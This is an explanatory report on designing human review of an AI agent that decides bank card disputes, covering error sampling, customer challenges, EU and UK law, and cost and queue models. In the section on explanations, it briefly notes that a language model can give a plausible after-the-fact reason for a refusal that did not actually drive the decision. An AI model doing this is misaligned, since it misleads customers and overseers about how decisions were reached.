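Sensitivity is the share of wrong conversations that the grader flags, here 80%, and specificity is the share of correct ones that it leaves alone, here 95%. With these figures, the formula correctly estimates five errors in 10,000 conversations. But if the bank mistakenly believes that specificity is 95.1%, the estimate rises to 18 errors, and if it believes 94.9%, the estimate falls below zero. For a fault this rare, people should count the errors in a random sample of conversations on the topic instead.

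### Finding vulnerable customers

A random sample also contains few conversations with customers who need extra help. If 400 of the 10,000 daily conversations involve a vulnerable customer, and 40 of those concern a bereavement, a sample of 100 will include about four vulnerable customers a day but a bereaved customer only every two or three days. The bank might then combine different groups of vulnerable customers in its figures. The FCA found a firm doing this because it had so few cases, and warned that combined figures can hide differences between groups. A bank could instead review ten bereavement conversations a day, which would give it 200 such conversations after 20 days.

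A bank can't find every vulnerable customer through the AI agent's own flags. If the agent flags only 300 of 400 vulnerable customers, the bank can look for the other 100 by searching the unflagged transcripts for a wider range of phrases, or by checking recent chats with customers who have since told a branch about an illness or a death.

The bank can also use mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and know in advance which signs the agent should notice. *What connects broccoli, AI and good practice* (Stevens, 2026) reports that mystery shopping by the British charity Money and Mental Health found some banks recognizing signs of vulnerability and getting customers to the right team faster. If 20 shoppers mention a recent bereavement and the agent hands over only 12 of them, the bank has found a serious gap without waiting for a bereaved customer to complain.

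## Can a customer's right to challenge a decision replace review beforehand?

A customer's right to challenge a decision can't replace review beforehand, because some customers never notice an error, some benefit from it, and others are harmed before anyone can correct it. In the European Union, offering this right doesn't by itself make an automated decision lawful. But when customers do notice errors, their challenges can correct more cases than reviewing a small random sample.

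In contestation, the customer prompts the review, whereas in sampling the bank chooses the cases. On the invented dispute desk, a customer reads that her claim was too late, replies that the parcel was due only last month, and a person looks at the case again. A case's chance of review depends on whether the customer understands the decision, disagrees with it and has time to write.

Of the desk's 1,000 refusals a day, 30 are wrong. If six of those 30 customers challenge the decision, and so do four whom the bank refused correctly, reviewers reopen ten cases. If they catch 80% of the errors, they correct about five. With a 2% random sample of all the desk's decisions, they would review 100 cases and correct, on average, fewer than one wrong refusal.

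Customers can also supply facts that the bank doesn't have. A reviewer who approves a case beforehand usually sees the same file as the agent, so she can't tell that a shop entered the wrong delivery date. The customer may have an email that shows the correct date.

When an error repeats, the share of affected customers who challenge it works like a sampling fraction. If it is 20%, it takes about six wrong refusals on average to produce one that leads reviewers to the misread late-parcel rule, compared with 63 under the 2% sample. But if customers take ten days to write and staff need another two to correct the agent, it will have wrongly refused about 126 customers by then. That is slightly more than the 113 in the earlier sampling example, where reviewers opened cases after three days.

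A reviewer who relies on the same misleading manual as the agent will refuse the customer again, and the customer will probably give up.

### What EU law prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

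The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. As the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) explains, a bank may make such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the customer's rights.
- The customer has given explicit consent.

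Even then, the customer must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. A bank therefore needs an exception before it can automate its refusals, and it must also have an appeals process, which isn't a legal justification by itself.

It is less clear whether refusing a card dispute is serious enough for the rule to apply. A wrongly refused claim may hardly affect a customer if it is for $18, but could affect her badly if it is for a month's rent. Even a small refusal could also deny her money she is legally entitled to, so it is risky to assume that small claims fall outside the rule.

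The EU may soon change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed new wording as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Several member states also wanted to keep the prohibition, and a compromise text from April did so, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

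The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let a bank rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the same decision. If several automated methods worked equally well, the bank would have to use the least intrusive one.

The member states announced an agreed position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations on the final law had to wait until Parliament agreed on its own position. Until the two sides adopt a final text, banks have to follow the existing Article 22.

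### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose her data and erase some entries she considered wrong.

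SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients decided whom to do business with.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low, so the score had in effect decided the application before it reached the bank.

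The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score. The lender might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ would then have a right to an explanation that neither company could be made to give.

The ruling doesn't treat every score as a decision, because it rests on a factual finding about how banks used SCHUFA's scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). That finding would not fit a lender that often approves people with low scores after looking at their income and savings.

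The same reasoning could apply to a dispute desk that buys fraud scores from a software company. If the bank refuses nearly every claim with a high fraud score, the score itself may be the decision, even though the supplier never sees the refusal letter. The bank should therefore use the contract to specify how the supplier will help explain scores and correct wrong ones.

### Does approval beforehand take a decision outside Article 22?

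A person's approval can take a decision outside Article 22, because it then no longer rests solely on automated processing. After the SCHUFA ruling, a bank can't count on this if the person nearly always follows the software. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement at the banks wasn't enough to avoid Article 22, since staff followed the scores in almost all cases.

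That goes a little further than the judgment. The court treated the earlier step of calculating the score as the decision, and no person took part in that step. It didn't examine how carefully anyone at a bank read the applications.

A customer of the dispute desk could still argue, similarly, that the agent's draft refusal settles the matter in almost all cases. If reviewers check all 1,000 draft refusals a day and recognize 80% of the errors, they overturn 24 and accept the other 976.

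The bank could reasonably answer that 970 of the drafts are correct, so its reviewers should accept nearly all of them. It also produces both the draft and the final decision, so it can explain both, and the gap that worried the court in the SCHUFA ruling doesn't arise. That ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and it doesn't settle how courts should treat an agent and a reviewer in the same bank.

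The bank's position is stronger if it can show that its reviewers catch planted errors, see the underlying records and can overturn a refusal without a manager's permission. Letting customers contest human-approved decisions on the same terms as automated ones would be safer still, because customers would have a remedy whichever way a court decides.

### An explanation the customer can use

A customer can't say what is wrong with a decision if she doesn't know how the bank reached it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment.

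When CK asked the agency how it had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy. She had no way to find out which fact had counted against her.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise, easy-to-understand explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. A company also can't refuse because its system is too complicated to explain.

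The judges suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, as one practical way to explain a decision. When it announced the ruling, the CJEU stressed that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision as well as understand it.

On the dispute desk, a specific explanation could determine whether a customer gives up or exposes a misread rule. Suppose customers have 90 days to claim for a missing parcel. A customer bought a lamp on March 1, the shop promised delivery by April 20, and she claimed on June 10. A letter that says only "your claim was too late" gives her little reason to object. A better letter would say that the bank counted 101 days from the purchase and would have accepted a claim until May 30. She could then reply that she had no missing parcel to report on March 1.

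The explanation has to describe what the agent did. A language model can write a plausible reason for a refusal afterward, even if that reason did not affect the decision, so the bank should base the letter on the logged rule and dates.

A company can't avoid explaining a decision just by invoking trade secrets either. According to Data Protection Report, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and may limit what the customer sees.

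### Other rights to reasons and review

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow more automated decisions, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Customers can still ask for human intervention and contest a significant decision if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Clicking "approve" without considering the case would be unlikely to count as meaningful involvement.

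The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers a broader right, which member states were due to apply from November 2026. The right covers credit checks that involve automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. Each country writes the directive into its own law, so a bank has to check the details in each country where it lends.

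US federal law gives no general right to have a person review an automated decision. An applicant who is refused credit is entitled to specific reasons, which may help her correct a mistake or apply elsewhere, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider. A customer who reports an error in an electronic transfer has a stronger right. The bank must investigate within the deadlines described earlier and correct any error it finds. If it finds none, it must explain its findings and, if she asks, give her copies of the documents it relied on.

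| Rule | What triggers the right | What the review must be able to change | Does a person's approval beforehand remove the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision | Possibly, if the person really decides |
| UK act of 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The decision | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful |
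| EU consumer credit directive | A credit check that involves automated processing | The assessment and the lending decision | No |
| US rules on credit refusals | A refusal of credit | Nothing, because the right is only to reasons | No |
| US rules on electronic transfers | The customer's notice of an error | The account, including any interest or fees owed | No |

Where a customer can contest a decision, the reviewer needs the authority to reverse it, not just explain it. A reviewer on the dispute desk should be able to post the credit, correct the file, and report a suspected fault in the rule to whoever maintains the agent. Preferably, the reviewer would be someone who didn't approve the original refusal.

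### Why a high success rate proves little

Customers can win 60% of their challenges even when the bank gets most of its decisions right, because those who believe the bank has made a mistake are much more likely to challenge a decision than those who know it was right. In the example above, six of the ten customers who challenge a refusal have a valid complaint, although only 3% of all refusals are wrong.

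The success rate depends on three numbers. If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused customers who challenge, and b is the share of correctly refused customers who do so, the proportion of valid challenges is:

e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The bank sees the result of this formula but doesn't know e, a or b. Very different banks can therefore have the same success rate, as in these invented figures for 1,000 refusals, where reviewers judge every challenge correctly.

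| | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Wrongly refused customers who challenge | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Correctly refused customers who challenge | 4 | 42 | 4 |
| Success rate | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Wrongly refused customers who get nothing | 24 | 12 | 114 |

Bank C makes four times as many mistakes as Bank A but has identical complaint figures. Bank B makes as many mistakes as Bank A, but its refusal messages include a "challenge this decision" button. Bank B helps three times as many customers as Bank A, yet its success rate is half as high. A manager could raise that rate by hiding the button.

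Complaints that reach an ombudsman, an independent body that settles complaints against companies, come from an even more selective group, because these customers have usually complained to the bank, lost and decided to continue. Few of them win if the bank pays every strong claim at once, since mostly weak claims are left, and more win if the bank rejects all complaints. The share of customers who win can therefore show how well a bank handles complaints, but it doesn't measure how often the bank's original decisions were wrong.

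The bank also can't tell from complaint figures how many wronged customers stay silent, since those customers aren't in them. It has to check refusals that nobody challenged. At Bank A, 990 refusals go unchallenged and 24 of them are wrong. If the bank checks 1,000 random unchallenged refusals over several days, reviewers who recognize 80% of errors will find about 19. Allowing for the errors they miss, the bank can estimate that about four wrongly refused customers stay silent for every one who complains.

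Challenges are still useful as a warning. If six customers in a week object to the date the agent counted from, the bank should check that rule immediately, whatever the overall success rate, and look for other customers it affected.

### The customers who never challenge

Some customers can't challenge an error because they don't know the bank made one. Wells Fargo wrongly recorded some borrowers as dead, and they never received a decision to contest. A better explanation wouldn't have helped them, though it might have helped the borrowers whom the bank refused easier loan terms because of faulty software.

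Other customers may suspect an error and still not challenge it. CK had to deal with a regulator and several courts to learn why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract. Most people wouldn't do that, and a customer who is ill or struggles with official letters may not send the first email. If a bank relies only on customers to challenge its decisions, its mistakes will do the most harm to the people least able to complain.

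Customers also have little reason to report errors in their favor. Of the dispute desk's 50 daily errors, 20 are wrong credits. If all 20 are too generous, customers' challenges can reveal at most the 30 wrong refusals. A merchant may object if the bank recovers the money from it through a chargeback, but probably nobody will object if the bank pays the credit itself.

Delay is a problem even for customers who win. OQ complained to a German regulator in October 2018, and the EU court ruled in December 2023. CK won a final judgment in Austria in October 2019, but she was still trying to enforce it when the EU court ruled in February 2025. In both cases, the national court then had to apply the ruling. These cases tested unsettled law, and a bank can correct an ordinary refusal within a day. But even a review the following week is too late for a customer who needs the money for Friday's rent.

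A bank can reduce this harm by inviting the customer to challenge a decision before it is executed. The agent could send her its proposed refusal, with the dates it used, and give her five days to respond. She could keep a provisional credit in the meantime. If she objected, a person would review the case before any refusal took effect. This wouldn't help customers who don't read the message or don't recognize the mistake, so the bank would still have to check some of the unchallenged refusals.

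## What does each arrangement cost in errors, staff time and customer delay?

Approving every case on the invented dispute desk stops the most errors, but it takes 333 hours of reviewers' time a day. Reviewing only the exceptions stops about half as many and takes 17 hours. Checking a 2% sample afterwards takes 7 hours and keeps nobody waiting, but it stops no errors before execution.

The table assumes that a review takes four minutes, that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they review, and that cases arrive evenly over ten hours. The bank has 35 reviewers on duty for blocking approval and three for exceptions. Under batch sign-off, ten reviewers inspect 50 cases from each batch of 250, and if they find an error, colleagues read the rest of the batch.

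| Arrangement | Errors stopped a day, out of 50 | Errors found later, per day | Reviewer hours a day | Average customer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | 40 | 0 | 333 | 6 minutes |
| Exception-only escalation, 5% flagged | 19 | 0 | 17 | None for most customers, 5 minutes for flagged cases |
| Batch sign-off | 19 | 0 | 155 | 35 minutes, or two hours and more if the batch fails |
| After-the-fact sampling, 2% | 0 | 0.8 | 7 | None |

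If a review takes four minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $2. Under blocking approval, batch sign-off or sampling, the bank then pays about $250 for each error it finds, because reviewers read ordinary cases and recognize an error in only one of every 125. Under exception-only escalation, it pays $26, because almost one flagged case in ten is wrong.

The table gives every error equal weight, although finding one late-parcel refusal can stop ten errors a day. It also shows batch sign-off on an ordinary day, when sign-off is least useful.

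### When does approval pay for itself?

Approval before execution is worth its cost if

h × p × L × (1 − s × r) > c + d

The terms are:

- h is the catch rate.
- p is the error rate.
- L is the loss from one error.
- s is the chance that the bank would find the error later anyway.
- r is the share of the loss it would then recover.
- c is the cost of one review.
- d is the cost of delaying one case.

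An approval review stops an error with probability h × p. Without the review, the bank would still have recovered an average of s × r of the loss, so stopping the error saves only the remaining 1 − s × r.

With h = 80%, p = 1%, s = 1.6%, r = 90%, c = $2 and no cost of delay, the two sides are equal when L is about $254. If the average dispute is for $80 and the loss is no larger than that, approving a case costs the bank $2 and saves it at most 63 cents on average.

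The bank has to include the customer's losses in L. A wrongful refusal leaves the disputed money with the bank, so counting only the bank's own losses would make wrongful refusals look profitable.

The break-even loss moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| What changes | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $254 |
| The bank can recover nothing (r = 0) | $250 |
| The bank learns of half the errors from customers (s = 50%) | $455 |
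| The bank learns of 90% of the errors from customers (s = 90%) | $1,316 |
| The bank learns of 90% but can recover nothing | $250 |
| Tired reviewers catch only 40% of errors | $507 |
| Delay costs $1 a case | $380 |
| Reviewers check only refusals, 3% of which are wrong | $85 |
| Reviewers check only flagged cases, 9.6% of which are wrong | $26 |

Irreversibility makes almost no difference when a bank finds only 1.6% of its errors afterwards, because the bank would recover very little even if every action were reversible. It matters much more when customers report most errors, because the bank could otherwise have corrected nearly all of them.

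Instant payments in Brazil show how low r can be. In 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned 9% of the money in fraud claims that banks had accepted (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026, *PixSim*). In one case, criminals began forwarding five victims' money within two to four minutes and moved R$863,000 through four layers of accounts in under five hours. With r = 9%, the break-even loss is only $272 even if customers report 90% of errors.

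For a systematic error, s can be close to 100%, because once the bank knows about the fault it can find the earlier victims in a lookback review. The break-even loss then rises to about $2,500, so approval is worth more against isolated errors than against systematic ones. This assumes the bank discovers the fault, which took Wells Fargo years.

Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes an earlier version of this rule from manufacturing, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming published in 1986. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Otherwise, it should inspect none. The rule assumes that the process is stable and that inspectors catch every defect.

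*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of the rule above for imperfect reviewers. It compares the error rate before review with the rate afterwards, including any errors the reviewers introduce. The simpler rule leaves out those introduced errors, which is a serious omission. If the dispute desk's reviewers stop 40 errors a day but turn 40 correct decisions into wrong ones, review achieves nothing at any value of L. Those 40 decisions would be less than 1% of the correct cases.

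The choice is also less all-or-nothing when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models harm that grows as people review a smaller share of an agent's actions. In its example of a low-stakes agent, errors cost on average about a third as much per action as reviews do, yet the lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. Card disputes are mostly separate cases, so this effect should be weaker on a dispute desk, although a wrong entry in a customer's file can mislead the agent the next time that customer complains.

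When reviewers can't check everything, they should start with the cases where they expect to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this order minimizes total cost for any given number of reviews, and that each further review saves less than the one before. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors, checking an $18 claim with a 10% chance of error saves $1.44 on average. Checking a $900 claim with a 1% chance of error saves $7.20, so it should go first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

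### What reviews and mistakes cost in practice

The $2 cost per review is low. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a US state where experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check the income figures in a food-benefit application and about seven and a half minutes to do broader checks. At the $40 an hour the paper assumes for wages and benefits, the broader check costs $5, which would raise the break-even loss on the dispute desk from $254 to $634.

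US banks spend between $9.08 and $10.32 to process a card dispute, according to Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025). That covers all the work on a dispute, so checking an agent's finished draft should cost less. Mastercard, which sells dispute software, also reports that banks need one employee for every "$13K-$14K" of disputes a year. The dollar signs are probably a mistake, and the figure is the number of disputes. Each employee would then handle about 54 disputes per working day, spending roughly nine minutes on each.

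Many banks already write off disputes below a set amount, which averages $17.90 among the banks in Mastercard's study. If a bank pays such claims automatically, its agent can't wrongly refuse them. The obvious risk is that customers will notice and exploit the policy. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a Mastercard-sponsored survey of 100 US card issuers, found that 20% didn't track how many transactions each customer disputed.

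The survey also suggests that a refusal costs a bank more than the disputed sum. In disputes that didn't involve fraud, 27% of issuers said customers used their card less after losing, and 76% said customers used it more after winning. These are the issuers' impressions, and customers may react differently when they know the refusal was correct.

Investigating false alarms can cost far more than reviewing a dispute. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) quotes industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts for money laundering and improper trading are false. If each investigation costs €35, as *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) assumes for payment alerts, a bank spends more than €700 on investigations for each genuine finding.

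Reviewing very small payments individually is not worth the cost. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) examined AI agents' payments, which had a median value of $0.007. Running its fraud detector and having people review the flagged payments, at an assumed $1 per review, cost $138 and protected $18. A person can still investigate an agent whose small payments look suspicious when taken together.

Banks know least about the cost of delay. When Britain prepared to let banks hold suspicious payments for longer, officials estimated that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments would raise a potential fraud alert. They expected banks to save £86.3 million in refunds to fraud victims, according to RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an opinion from the committee that checks the government's cost estimates. Nobody estimated the cost of delaying legitimate payments. Researchers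 assume a figure instead, such as the €12 of customer "friction" per alert in *KONTOGRAPH*. A bank could improve on these assumptions by recording how many customers call, complain or cancel while a payment is on hold.

Reviewer fatigue can also cost a bank money. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) analyzes 26,501 decisions that 30 officers at a large bank made in one month on whether to ease the terms of business loans. A typical application was about four percentage points less likely to be approved between noon and 2 p.m. than before 11 a.m. The officers usually rejected applications, and they seem to have defaulted to rejection as they tired. If they had kept to their early-morning standard all day, the bank would have collected an estimated $509,023 more, or about $19 per decision.

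On a dispute desk, accepting the agent's draft is the easy choice, so tired reviewers would probably let more errors through. The bank may also need many more reviews to reach the same accuracy. In one set of tests in *READY or Not* (2026), lowering reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that had to go to a person by 23 percentage points, to 76%.

Mortgage errors cost Wells Fargo an average of $24,000 per account, which is at the high end of the scale. At that loss, the rule favors approval before execution even if only one decision in 9,500 is wrong, as long as reviewers don't rely on the same faulty figures as the software.

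### How long do cases wait for a reviewer?

A reviewer who is busy most of the day can have a long queue even though she keeps up with her work. Cases don't arrive at regular intervals, and some take longer than others. If both vary at random in the way standard queueing models assume, the average wait before a review starts is

u/(1 − u) × review time,

where u is the share of the time she is busy. With four-minute reviews, customers wait 16 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and 76 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. A manager who fills the last gaps in her day gets 19% more reviews from her and makes customers wait almost five times as long.

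A shared queue shortens the wait because the next free reviewer takes each case. With separate queues, a case can wait behind a difficult dispute while another reviewer has nothing to do.

| Share of time busy | One reviewer with her own queue | Ten reviewers with a shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

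This is why blocking approval delays customers so little in the first table, even though its 35 reviewers are busy 95% of the time. Small teams need more spare capacity to keep waits short. The 250 daily exceptions keep two reviewers busy 83% of the time, and a case waits about nine minutes. A third reviewer cuts the wait to less than a minute.

A few unusually long reviews can make the average wait much longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the general formula for waiting time, which includes a factor for how much review times vary. Suppose 98 of every 100 reviews take two minutes and the other two take 102 minutes each. The average review still takes four minutes, but the average wait for a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the time rises from 16 minutes to 106. A bank can avoid much of this delay by moving complicated disputes to a separate team as soon as a reviewer recognizes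 them.

If cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, the backlog keeps growing. With only 30 reviewers for blocking approval, the dispute desk would receive 500 cases an hour and finish 450, leaving 500 waiting after ten hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses Little's law to calculate the expected wait in such a backlog, dividing the number of waiting cases by the number that reviewers finish per hour. Here the expected wait is 67 minutes if the reviewers stay late. Otherwise, the customers wait until the next day.

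Reviewers in a hurry may also check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer minimizing total cost opens only the riskier drafts when the queue is long. In their numerical example, when risky drafts became more common, the reviewer raised her risk threshold for checking a draft from 11% to 33%. This is a calculation, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means a bank shouldn't treat the catch rate as fixed when it cuts staff.

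The timing of shifts can matter as much as their number. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Brazil's instant payments, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment goes through. In the simulation, 52% of alerts expired without a decision when the bank spread its analysts evenly over the day, compared with 2% when it scheduled the same number of hours to match the times at which payments arrived.

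Halving the team raised the share to 77%. A rule that sent fewer payments to analysts when the queue was long kept the share to 12% and stopped more of the victims' money from leaving their banks. A bank can't use the model to work out how many analysts it needs, because some of the model's assumptions make fraud easier to detect than it really is.

### What would a mixed design cost?

A bank can combine arrangements so that reviewers spend most of their time where the expected loss is high. A comparable case is Chohlas-Wood's simulation of US food benefits. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of these benefits if their payment error rate reaches 6%. He compared three ways to choose applications for a check before payment: a statistical risk score, specific discrepancies flagged by an AI model, and both together.

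When reviewers used both risk scores and AI flags, they checked the flagged cases first, starting with the riskiest, and then searched other risky cases for errors the AI had missed. This brought 26 of 27 states and districts below 6%, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost seven times as much. AI flags alone weren't enough in states such as Massachusetts because the AI couldn't find income that an applicant had never mentioned.

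Much of the saving depends on the assumptions that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a file without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Nobody has yet shown that an AI model can flag these errors as reliably as assumed. The combination remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions one at a time.

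The bank could use the break-even losses as a starting point for the dispute desk's limits, requiring approval for refusals above $85 and credits above $500. These large actions are the hardest to reverse. Triggers would select exceptions from the remaining cases, and independent reviewers would check a random sample of all cases, including those a colleague had approved.

The following figures are for a hypothetical day on which 400 refusals and 100 credits exceed the limits and the triggers flag 200 of the other 4,500 cases.

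| Part of the design | Reviews a day | Wrong cases among them | Errors caught | Hours | Cost at $2 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above the limits | 500 | 13 | 10.4 before execution | 33 | $1,000 |
| Exceptions | 200 | 18 | 14.4 before execution | 13 | $400 |
| Random sample of all cases | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 after execution | 7 | $200 |
| Total | 800 | 31.5 | 25.2 | 53 | $1,600 |

The bank stops about 25 errors a day before execution, compared with 40 if every action required approval. Stopping the other 15 would cost another $8,400 a day, or about $550 each. Those errors are in refusals of up to $85 and credits of up to $500, so the bank would usually spend more to prevent a mistake than the customer had at stake.

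Reviewing the large refusals also helps customers with small ones. If four of the ten wrong late-parcel refusals exceed $85, reviewers who know the correct rule will almost certainly catch at least one on the first day, which gives the bank a chance to correct all ten.

If those reviewers have misread the rule themselves, the bank has to rely on the random sample. People who know the correct rule will find the fault in the sample after about six days on average, or after more than nine if the bank leaves approved cases out of it.

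The 700 cases a day that wait for a decision need six reviewers on duty, which would keep the average wait to about a minute and a half. With five, the average wait would be ten minutes, and one absence would make the queue grow all day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organizations set a maximum load per reviewer in advance and, when cases exceed it, let cases wait longer, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Since the bank has ten business days to decide a dispute and a quick but wrong refusal helps nobody, a manager on the dispute desk could hold the agent's small refusals until the afternoon.
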